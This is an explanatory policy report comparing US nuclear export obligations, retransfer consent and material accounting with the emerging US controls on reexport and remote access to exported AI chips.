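# Nuclear obligations and retransfer consent as models for controlling the use of exported AI chips

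## The conditions nuclear suppliers attach and how consent works

Countries that export nuclear fuel and reactors attach conditions that stay in force long after delivery. A buyer may need the supplier's permission to send used fuel to another country, even decades after the sale. People in the nuclear trade call these lasting conditions obligations. Governments exporting AI chips now also face the question of how to keep some control over goods after they are sold, and obligations are one answer.

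An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. An item's end use is what its final holder uses it for. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Nuclear lawyers call this a retransfer, a term that also covers shipments of material produced with the supplied goods.

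The United States sets conditions on nuclear exports mainly through agreements with other governments. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars exports of reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel to any country without a cooperation agreement, usually called a Section 123 agreement. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 in force, with partners that include 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Most run for 30 years. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, stress that an agreement sets the terms for trade but does not guarantee any trade.

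### Why the conditions reach past the goods

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and releases energy. Enrichment plants use the same technology to raise that share to below 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict controls, points out that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

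Inside a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. It can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb.

A supplier that sells a reactor and low-enriched fuel has also sold a means of making plutonium, and a condition that covered only the delivered goods would leave out the plutonium, which is the dangerous part. US law also covers derived items, meaning things the buyer produces by using what the supplier sold. The statutory term for most of them is "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

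### The nine conditions

Section 123a, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires nuclear cooperation agreements to include nine conditions, some of which apply only to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states.

| | Condition | Covers supplied items | Covers material produced with them | Duration or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards on material and equipment | Yes | Yes | Outlasts the agreement |
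| 2 | IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activity in the country | Yes, and everything else | Yes | Condition of continued supply |
| 3 | No use in a nuclear explosive or for any other military purpose | Yes | Yes | |
| 4 | Return of goods on US demand | Yes | Yes | Right to demand return |
| 5 | No retransfer without US consent | Yes | Yes | |
| 6 | Adequate physical security | Nuclear material | Yes | |
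| 7 | No enrichment or reprocessing without prior US approval | Nuclear material | Yes | |
| 8 | Storage of plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only at sites the US has approved | Yes | Yes | |
| 9 | All of the above for anything made with sensitive nuclear technology | Technology | Yes, including whole plants | |

Safeguards are accounting and inspection, mainly by the IAEA, to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They are the only condition that the statute expressly requires to continue for as long as the goods remain under the buyer's control, even if the agreement lapses or either side ends it. Consent rights and peaceful-use promises survive in the same way only if negotiators write that into the agreement, which they commonly do.

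The right of return arises when the buyer detonates a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. Negotiators can add other triggers. Kerr and Nikitin note that under the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the United States may also demand its goods back if the Emirates begin to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. But the right is only a legal claim, and a government that has just tested a bomb would have to cooperate in handing over its plutonium. The clause is therefore probably more useful as a deterrent than as a way to recover material.

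All these promises bind governments. A power company is not a party to a Section 123 agreement, so its government has to pass the conditions on through domestic licences and regulation. The agreements are also generally reciprocal. Australian uranium in an American reactor, for example, is subject to Australian conditions, which US operators must record with obligation codes in their accounts.

Each shipment then needs its own licence, normally from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 127 of the act, printed as the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, sets six criteria for the licence. They repeat much of the list above: safeguards, no explosive use, physical security, consent to retransfer, consent to reprocessing, and the same terms for whatever the buyer builds with sensitive technology. Section 127 also lets the United States approve a retransfer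 only if the new recipient accepts the section's conditions, so they continue to apply when the goods change hands.

The lists in sections 123 and 127 differ on which material needs consent for retransfer. If a buyer runs foreign fuel through an American-supplied reactor, section 123 requires consent before the resulting plutonium leaves the buyer's country, because it covers material made in a supplied facility. The retransfer criterion in section 127 mentions only material made from supplied material.

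Lesser components can be exported on lighter terms. Kerr and Nikitin describe a separate provision, section 109, which allows the NRC to license some equipment without a Section 123 agreement. The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on the equipment, agree not to use it for nuclear explosives, and promise not to retransfer it without consent.

### One retransfer request, step by step

In August 1978 the Department of Energy told the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Japan's request was the first test of a procedure that Congress had created five months earlier and that still governs such requests.

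The government that holds the material asks for consent, and the Secretary of Energy decides whether to grant it. Under section 131 of the act, as currently codified, the secretary must first obtain the agreement of the Secretary of State and consult the NRC and the Secretary of Defense. The State Department leads any policy negotiations. If any of the four believes that the transfer might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department prepares a written assessment of the safeguards and peaceful-use promises. The State Department has 60 days to do so, and the Department of Energy may not sign during that time.

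The basic legal test is that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The Secretary of Energy must put that finding in writing and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, with a notice of the proposed approval. The approval cannot take effect until 15 days after publication. US law calls such an approval a "subsequent arrangement". The term covers a broad range of government-level dealings under an existing cooperation agreement, including supply contracts, storage of spent fuel and physical security as well as retransfers.

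Requests that involve reprocessing, as Japan's did, face further requirements. The secretary has to send both committees a report giving reasons, then wait 15 days while Congress is in session. A stricter test applies to reprocessing at plants that had not reprocessed power-reactor fuel before March 1978, and to transferring more than 500 grams of plutonium from such a plant to a country without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the risk of proliferation will not rise significantly. They must give the most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

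That last test, timely warning, seems to be the most useful piece of drafting in the procedure. Officials can apply it by estimating whether inspectors would notice a loss before a weapons programme could use the material, whereas "not inimical" leaves them almost complete discretion.

### Asking every time, or once

The United States approved the Japanese request, and the two countries continued to make similar arrangements for a decade. In 1988, a revised cooperation agreement instead provided advance consent, a single approval for a defined class of future acts. It allowed Japan, for 30 years, to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the separated plutonium still had to be returned to Japan by sea, which required a further 30-year consent that took effect in October 1988. The agreement was controversial, but Congress did not block it.

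India's 2008 agreement falls in between. It grants consent to reprocess on condition that India first builds a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed in July 2010 sets the procedures for two such plants and allows US officials to inspect physical protection there. The two governments would need a new arrangement, which would have to go to Congress, before any further plant could handle fuel from US-supplied reactors.

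Case-by-case consent lets the supplier judge each request on current facts, such as who governs the country, how the last shipment went, and what inspectors have found. It also gives the supplier regular leverage, which buyers dislike because a utility that plans fuel contracts and plants over decades cannot easily rely on a permission that a later administration may withhold. Congress recognized this problem, and Section 131 provides for "timely consideration" of reprocessing requests and faster handling where an agreement already sets out the terms.

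Advance consent removes that uncertainty and spares both governments much routine paperwork, but the supplier has to foresee, when it signs, the circumstances in which it would later want to refuse. The Indian formula limits this risk by tying consent to named facilities under inspection, so the supplier reviews the arrangement only when something new appears. Advance consent seems better for a large volume of similar transfers between trusted partners, but the argument for requiring a request each time is stronger when the partner is new or the technology's risks are still changing.

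### India's 1974 test and the law of 1978

None of these controls existed when Canada supplied India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, in the 1950s. The United States sold heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the parties never specified whether those could include an explosion, and no international inspectors monitored the reactor. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant, and in May 1974 it detonated a device in the Rajasthan desert, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada rejected that interpretation and cut off nuclear cooperation, but by then it had no control over the plutonium.

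Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* show that the act added six of the nine conditions in section 123: lasting safeguards, safeguards across the whole country, the right of return, consent to reprocessing and enrichment, approval of storage sites, and the clause on sensitive technology. Congress also reworded the other three. It changed the peaceful-use guarantee to rule out "any nuclear explosive device" instead of "atomic weapons", which removed the argument India had used.

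The act also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that the President finds has tested a nuclear device or materially violated its safeguards after March 1978. The same cut-off applies to any country that has materially violated its cooperation agreement. The President can waive the cut-off on national security grounds, subject to congressional review.

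The new terms were harder to apply to goods already exported. Where an older agreement lacked them, the U.S. Code directs the President to "vigorously seek" them for past exports. Congress could do little more, because the other country had already signed the agreement and received the goods. The stricter law also remained subject to political change. In 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements that India's nuclear test had prompted, and the agreement with India, which included consent to reprocessing, followed two years later.

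### The 2026 Saudi agreement

The statute sets a minimum, and a supplier has to bargain for anything beyond it. US officials have at times asked partners to commit to forgoing enrichment and reprocessing altogether, often called the "gold standard", and to adopting the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to places a country has not declared. The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 contains neither commitment.

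The US-Saudi deal keeps the US right of consent. The Arms Control Association reads the text as allowing Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium covered by the deal only if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant using US technology could enrich to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a second study. In place of the Additional Protocol, a bilateral arrangement gives the IAEA short-notice access to "covered sites", where cooperation with the United States takes place. Two side letters remain confidential. *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that if the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years.

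Menton (2026) reports in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that supporters of the deal argue refusing it would send the business to rivals who have historically asked for fewer assurances. Saudi Arabia had already sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The deal commits it to partner with "qualified suppliers", a list meant to favour American firms, and US involvement would bring some influence over the programme. Menton also concedes that only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the gold standard.

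Critics reply that Saudi Arabia's intentions make this case different. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb. The Arms Control Association objects mainly to the inspection terms, because the bilateral arrangement appears to give the IAEA no right to visit undeclared sites, which the Additional Protocol is meant to provide. It also doubts the commercial benefits, noting that no US company has sold India a reactor since the 2008 agreement.

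The argument that rival suppliers would step in is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Several countries would sell Saudi Arabia a power station, but neither Russia nor China has supplied it with enrichment technology, and Menton finds little sign that either wants to transfer such technology to its clients. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of 48 exporting states, also call for an Additional Protocol or an equivalent arrangement before enrichment technology is sold, although they are not binding. Few of Washington's partners have renounced enrichment, but only Argentina and Brazil lack an Additional Protocol, so waiving the protocol departs further from practice than permitting enrichment. Other buyers will notice easier terms, and the Emirates' agreement allows them to seek revision if a neighbour obtains such terms from Washington.

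President Trump added a political condition that is not in the text of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation deal. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that he declared the deal "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel.

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August without seeking an exemption from any of the nine conditions, so it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. That would require enough votes to override a veto. *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reported a House resolution in September. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a Senate resolution on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution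 of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they expected a vote within days, but Reuters, in a story that The Express Tribune carried, considered the measure unlikely to pass both houses (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, predicts in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the agreement will enter into force later in December. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, could still attach conditions to the export licences. Congress did this after approving a cooperation agreement with China in 1985. It withheld licences until the President certified China's conduct, which no President did until January 1998.

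## How obligated nuclear material is tracked, and how well

A supplier can use its right to refuse a retransfer only if someone records which material the right covers. The United States keeps this record in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database that the Department of Energy manages and pays for jointly with the NRC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined it several times. According to GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), about 420 companies, laboratories and other bodies report to NMMSS, which processes around a million transaction records a year and costs about $4 million to run. The database covers 17 nuclear materials and records foreign obligations on six of them: natural, depleted and enriched uranium, uranium-233, plutonium and thorium.

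### From shipping notice to annual statement

*Obligations Accounting*, Hembree's set of training slides for NMMSS users, describes two notices that the exporting government sends for an import to the United States. The first, sent before the material moves, establishes that the material will come under the cooperation agreement on arrival, and that the recipient may lawfully hold it and accepts responsibility for protecting it. The second confirms the shipment. US officials acknowledge both notices and alert the receiving site.

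The sites then report the movement on Form 741. Under NRC instructions from August 2020, the shipper files by the end of the next working day and the receiver within ten days. For an import, the American recipient fills in both halves. Each obligation gets its own line with a weight, a material type and a two-character obligation code. Code 31 means Australia, 32 Canada, 34 Japan, and 33 Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which deals with the United States as a single partner. Material with several obligations takes a combined code.

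Each site also reports its stock at least once a year, and NMMSS staff compare the figures, including obligations, with the database. The Department of Energy then sends partner governments an annual statement of their obligated material in the United States, which they check against their own records. These statements generally give national totals without naming sites.

Suppose an American utility buys natural uranium mined in Australia, which arrives under code 31. The utility sends it for enrichment to a New Mexico plant that uses European centrifuges and is owned by Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. The plant removes the natural uranium from its books and enters two products, enriched uranium and depleted uranium. Both carry code 93, for Australia and the enrichment technology. If the utility's reactor contains a major component that Japan supplied under its own agreement,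 the fuel's code becomes 71, for Australia, Japan and the enrichment technology. The plutonium that forms in the fuel takes the same code, so all three sets of conditions apply to it even though it was never exported.

The codes are easy to get wrong. Hembree's slides give code 87 to Australia and Japan, a pair that already has code 81, while the NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes* gives 87 to Australia and Canada. Meehan, Dessaules and Tabatabai (2019), in *Management of Foreign Obligated Nuclear Material in the United States*, acknowledged that daily accounting was difficult for the sites because no single guide brought the reporting rules together. The NMMSS programme wrote a manual to serve as that guide.

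### Fuel barred from weapons work

The Department of Energy treats everything the New Mexico plant enriches as foreign-obligated because of its centrifuges. This affects the production of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the weapons programme needs a steady supply. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, makes it in a commercial reactor, Watts Bar 1, which the department requires to run entirely on unobligated fuel.

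The Department of Energy reasons that cooperation agreements rule out military use. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) reports the department's view that international agreements oblige the United States to use domestically developed enrichment technology for national security needs. The department's *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) Users Guide* (2022) also prohibits foreign-obligated material in its rules for transfers to and from the Department of Defense. GAO describes the tritium position as based on both law and policy, which suggests that a later administration might have some room to change it.

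The restriction became a practical problem in May 2013, when the country's only source of unobligated enriched uranium, a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, stopped enriching. In 2015 the department expected its remaining stock to last until some time between 2038 and 2041, provided it diluted uranium from dismantled weapons and preserved unobligated fuel through book exchanges. The United States has accepted a fuel shortage in its weapons programme because of conditions attached to foreign centrifuges, which is probably the best evidence that obligations change what governments do.

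### Atoms that cannot be told apart

Uranium-235 atoms from Australia and Kazakhstan are identical, and an enrichment plant feeds uranium from many mines through the same machines, so no measurement can sort the product by supplier afterwards. Accountants therefore attach obligations to quantities of uranium.

Obligation tracking relies on two principles, equivalence and proportionality. Equivalence allows one amount of material to substitute for another of the same kind. Hembree and Beacom's *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping* specifies that the two amounts must match in quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form. Proportionality means that the output of a process carries obligations in the same ratio as the input. Sites commonly apply both principles through pool accounting, which treats all stock of one type as a single pool and records how much of it is obligated to each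 supplier. A bank similarly keeps a balance for each customer without setting aside particular notes.

If a reactor is loaded with 20,000 kg of uranium fuel and 5,000 kg of it is obligated to Canada, then 25 per cent of the plutonium in the spent fuel is also obligated to Canada. If the spent fuel contains 200 kg of plutonium, Canada's share is 50 kg. The operator cannot claim that the Canadian fuel produced less. If the reactor came from another supplier with a claim on whatever it produces, all 200 kg is obligated to that supplier, and 50 kg of it carries both obligations.

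Losses are also divided among obligations in proportion to their shares of the stock. An NRC worked example assigns 998 grams of plutonium lost to radioactive decay as follows: 419 grams to the Japanese obligation, 409 to the Canadian and 170 to the Euratom.

Equivalence also lets sites exchange obligations without moving any material. Suppose site A holds 100 kg of enriched uranium, all obligated to Australia, and site B holds 100 kg of the same material with no obligations. To exchange obligations on 40 kg, site A files a Form 741 with action code X, and site B responds with code Y.

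| | A: obligated | A: unobligated | B: obligated | B: unobligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 kg | 0 kg | 0 kg | 100 kg |
| After the 40 kg exchange | 60 kg | 40 kg | 40 kg | 60 kg |
| After A passes obligations on 75 kg to a third site | −15 kg | 115 kg | 40 kg | 60 kg |
| After A receives 30 kg from Australia | 15 kg | 115 kg | 40 kg | 60 kg |

The third row shows a negative balance. Site A passed on obligations it did not yet have because it was expecting a delivery, so its books list 115 kg of unobligated uranium in a store that holds 100 kg. GAO compares this to writing a cheque before the money is in the account. The Australian delivery corrects the balance, but if it never came, the site would have to obtain the missing obligations from someone else. Reporting deadlines can also cause a negative balance when a site has not overcommitted, because it must report what it ships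 within a day but has ten days to report what it receives.

An exchange moves the peaceful-use promise from one quantity of uranium to an equal amount of identical uranium elsewhere, so the total under Australian conditions stays the same. In 2014 and 2015, three commercial facilities each made an exchange to preserve unobligated fuel for tritium production. Atoms mined in Australia could therefore, in principle, end up in a reactor that serves the weapons programme. Australia gives up its claim to those particular atoms, but it could not have traced them through an enrichment plant anyway. The arrangement is sound as long as the two amounts are alike and both exist, which an auditor has to check.

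### The 2016 audit

GAO examined all 817 exchanges between US sites from October 2003, when obligation accounting began in NMMSS, to November 2015. Commercial facilities licensed by the NRC made 802 of them, mostly to give customers uranium with the obligations they wanted and to avoid the cost and risk of moving it. Many utilities prefer unobligated fuel because it means less bookkeeping. One company told the auditors that it "could not operate" without exchanges. About 92 per cent of the exchanges involved Australian or Canadian obligations.

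The auditors tested whether the two parties to each exchange had reported the same material, weight and obligation, and interviewed all the sites involved. Nearly everything matched, but five exchanges had mismatched dates, all from before the programme added an automatic check in 2013. Two involved uranium enriched to 5.05 and 5.13 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit for exchanges. Officials attributed this to rounding. GAO judged the data generally reliable.

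That finding is limited because matching reports show only that two sites agree with each other. If both sites made the same error, their reports would still match, and only the comparison with physical stock might reveal it. The 817 also leave out exchanges between customer accounts at a single site, which NMMSS does not record and which one company described as frequent.

Negative balances were the main weakness. Of 169 sites with obligated material, 17 had one between annual or half-yearly reconciliations. Officials blamed the reporting lag for 11 cases and commercial practice for the other six, in which plants delivered uranium carrying particular obligations before receiving any that carried them. One of the cases blamed on the lag lasted 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007, and remained after three reconciliations. The site had assigned too many obligations to its outgoing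 shipments. Officials said that no negative balance had remained after a reconciliation since 2010, but GAO could not confirm this because later revisions had altered the old data. Officials said they would cover any shortfall from the national security stock of unobligated uranium, which also supplies the tritium programme.

The agencies have since tightened the rules. According to GAO, the department introduced a report on each site's obligations in September 2017 and now uses it monthly. In guidance issued in 2018 and revised in 2020, NRC warns sites against negative balances, and NMMSS does not close a site's accounts for a period until its obligations balance. GAO has closed all its recommendations from the audit as implemented.

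### American material abroad

The United States keeps much better records of foreign suppliers' material on its territory than of its own material overseas. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), GAO asked the Department of Energy and the NRC for a current inventory of US nuclear material abroad, by country and site, but neither could provide one. NMMSS staff said their database accurately recorded exports but did not show what foreign sites currently held, because nobody systematically reported what happened to the material after delivery.

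Congress had asked for much the same thing in 1992. It gave the NRC 90 days to report where exported highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more, and usable in weapons) was and how its holders had used it. The resulting exercise, completed in January 1993, verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7 per cent. US estimates matched the partner's figure in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight more the partner did not answer in time. US officials could not confirm where the remaining material, roughly 16,000 kg, was, though this does not mean it had gone missing. They did not finish checking after the deadline passed.

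Agreements generally let the United States request inventory figures, but it reconciled them annually with only five partners, and only one of those gave details by site. According to a 2010 department presentation, the report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the report for Euratom, which then covered 27 countries, was one page.

Physical security was harder still to check. GAO read all 27 agreements then in force and found that none gave US officials a specific right to inspect how American material was protected. US teams visited when the host country allowed it. On 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, sites met IAEA security guidelines 27 times and fell short 21 times, and the results of the other seven visits are unknown. After 13 of the 21 failures, the teams took five years or more to return.

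The Departments of Energy and State and the NRC rejected most of GAO's recommendations. They called comprehensive tracking impractical and unwarranted, and argued that IAEA safeguards already gave assurance about where material was. They also expected partners to demand the same access to American sites. Reporting by site would also be uneven, because Australia would have to account for a few facilities and the United States for hundreds. The State Department added that partners had never refused a visit its teams requested.

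The agencies have a good case where the concern is a government secretly diverting material to weapons, since IAEA inspectors look for missing material regardless of who supplied it. But the inspectors do not record obligations, and the IAEA keeps countries' inventories confidential, even from the supplier. So it cannot tell Washington whether a partner has retransferred or reprocessed American material without US consent. Safeguards also do not protect stored material from theft. The United States was largely relying on its partners to report their own breaches of its consent rights.

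Some of this has improved. The department completed an inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reports that the inventory found more than 13,000 kg. A similar inventory of plutonium had only begun by June 2017, and officials expected it to take years. According to GAO, the agencies did not adopt site-by-site reporting or a central database of material overseas, and the State Department declined to seek access rights because it did not believe partners would accept them.

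The record on visits is mixed. The department told GAO that it had finished its corrective work by September 2014, and its records listed visits to almost all of the most sensitive sites where hosts allowed them. A year later, GAO still counted 11 key sites, holding more than 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium, that no US team had assessed in over 20 years. Some of the 11 may have gone unassessed because their hosts refused visits.

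### Stricter suppliers and the dispute with India

Australia shows that closer tracking is possible. GAO found that Australia reconciles its accounts with each partner every year and reports to its Parliament on the location and use of all Australian nuclear material. NRC officials described Australia's requirements as among the strictest anywhere. Its task is simpler, though, because it exports uranium and has no nuclear power industry holding other countries' material.

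Euratom kept the accounts of Britain's obligated nuclear material until the end of 2020, when Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation took over. Because Britain has a nuclear weapons programme, US sites must mark each transfer to or from the country as peaceful or non-peaceful, and only the peaceful transfers are reported to the IAEA.

India has disputed whether it must report separately to its suppliers. It keeps some of its nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards and others, including those that serve its weapons programme, outside them. Imported uranium may go only to the safeguarded plants. Indian officials argued that IAEA inspection of those plants was enough and that India should not have to list each supplier's uranium and the plutonium made from it. Canada signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2010, but the two governments argued over reporting and did not bring it into force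 until 2013. In January 2015, President Obama and Prime Minister Modi said they had resolved a similar dispute between the United States and India.

John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, raised the same objection to his country's 2014 agreement with India. He argued that without Indian reports on Australian material, Australia could not tell whether India was keeping to the conditions. The agreement took effect in November 2015.

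## Writing lasting conditions into AI chip exports

US export rules already give the US government some control over AI chips after the first sale. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to regulate reexports and in-country transfers, in which a chip stays in the same foreign country but changes user or use. A Thai company that wants to resell American chips to a Chinese one needs a US licence, much as Japan needed US consent to send spent fuel to Britain.

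Nuclear agreements bind governments, but chip rules mostly bind companies directly through licences, and the governments of the countries where those companies operate have usually made no commitments. The US government can therefore add a new condition without negotiating it and apply it to chips that are already abroad, which Congress could not do for nuclear goods in 1978. It can also drop a condition just as easily. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the chip rules, extended its controls on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended the change within six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

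Most of the nine nuclear conditions have some counterpart for chips, though several exist only on paper.

| Nuclear condition | Nearest counterpart for chips | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on supplied items | International audits of chips and data centres | Proposal |
| Safeguards across the whole country | A certified national system for regulating advanced AI | Proposal |
| No explosive or military use | Licence requirements for military uses and users | US law |
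| Return of goods on demand | None | |
| Consent to retransfer | Licence for reexport or in-country transfer | US law |
| Physical security | Security requirements in the 2025 Gulf approvals | Individual deals |
| Consent to enrichment or reprocessing | Licence before a data centre supplies significant computing power to companies from listed countries | US law since November 2026 |
| Storage only at approved sites | Large groups of chips only in monitored facilities | Proposal |
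| Same terms for anything made with sensitive technology | Control of chips made abroad with US technology | US law |

### Which chips and which recipients

BIS defines the goods largely by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. The rules also cover chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips.

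US export rules normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters can no longer use this exemption for advanced chips when they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. The rules then still apply after the chips are built into a foreign server, just as Australian uranium keeps its obligation after an enrichment plant mixes it with uranium from elsewhere.

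Nuclear conditions depend mainly on which country holds the material. That test works poorly for chips, because a Chinese company can own a data centre in Malaysia. BIS therefore also looks at where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A licence is required if the headquarters is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which lists the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates the headquarters test to November 2023.

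In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where any shipment of advanced chips needs a licence. It believes they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty. In nuclear terms, the exemption is a form of advance consent.

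### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. BIS had concluded in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence.

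BIS first addressed remote access through the terms of individual licences. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. In return, the recipient must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These terms apply to chips going to China and Macau, so they did not cover the foreign data centres that Chinese companies were renting.

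The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. The interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, with public comment to follow. Exporters and later holders now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in the listed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers access at a single data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole.

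The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence, even if they had no role in the original export. This is the closest that US chip rules come to the nuclear right of consent to reprocessing, because in both cases the new activity creates a danger that the original sale did not.

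BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers. It argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption avoids restricting a large class of ordinary business, but someone has to check that a tenant with thousands of chips is really using them for recommendations.

Another gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The new control applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

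### One data centre under the new rule

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 4,000 H100s in early 2025, when it needed no US licence, and rents them to local banks and universities. In January 2027 an AI company from Beijing asks to rent 600 of them. Those chips total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the Malaysian company can accept without asking anyone.

In June the Beijing company wants 300 more chips, which would bring its total to about 14.2 million TPP. The Malaysian company must now apply to BIS before it supplies the extra capacity. Placing the 300 chips at a second site would not remove this requirement if the two sites share work over a network as a single system. Signing the contract with the customer's Singapore subsidiary would not remove it either, because the ultimate parent is still in Beijing. A second Chinese tenant would probably count towards the same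 total, although Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on how access is added up.

If the company had been renting 900 chips to Chinese customers before the rule appeared, it would have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it would have to stop the rentals or "face future export restrictions".

The company also needs a licence to buy 1,000 more chips, even if every customer is Malaysian, because Malaysia is one of the five added countries. An American competitor nearby could import the same chips without a licence, provided the exporter filed its reports. The Malaysian government has no role in the licensing or reporting.

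### Who answers, and what follows a breach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications under the new rule case by case. Unlike the Department of Energy with its nuclear approvals, BIS generally keeps its licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it treats similar data centres alike. The division of responsibility is also unusual, as BIS attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

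A drafter could borrow the "timely warning" test from nuclear export rules. Officials would then ask whether the United States would learn of a forbidden training run before it finished. Training the most capable models takes months, so monthly reports on who is using a data centre might meet the test, while an annual inventory would not.

Wilful violations of the 2018 act carry up to 20 years in prison, which deters companies with staff or assets within reach of American courts. Against other companies, BIS relies mainly on refusing future sales, often by adding them to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

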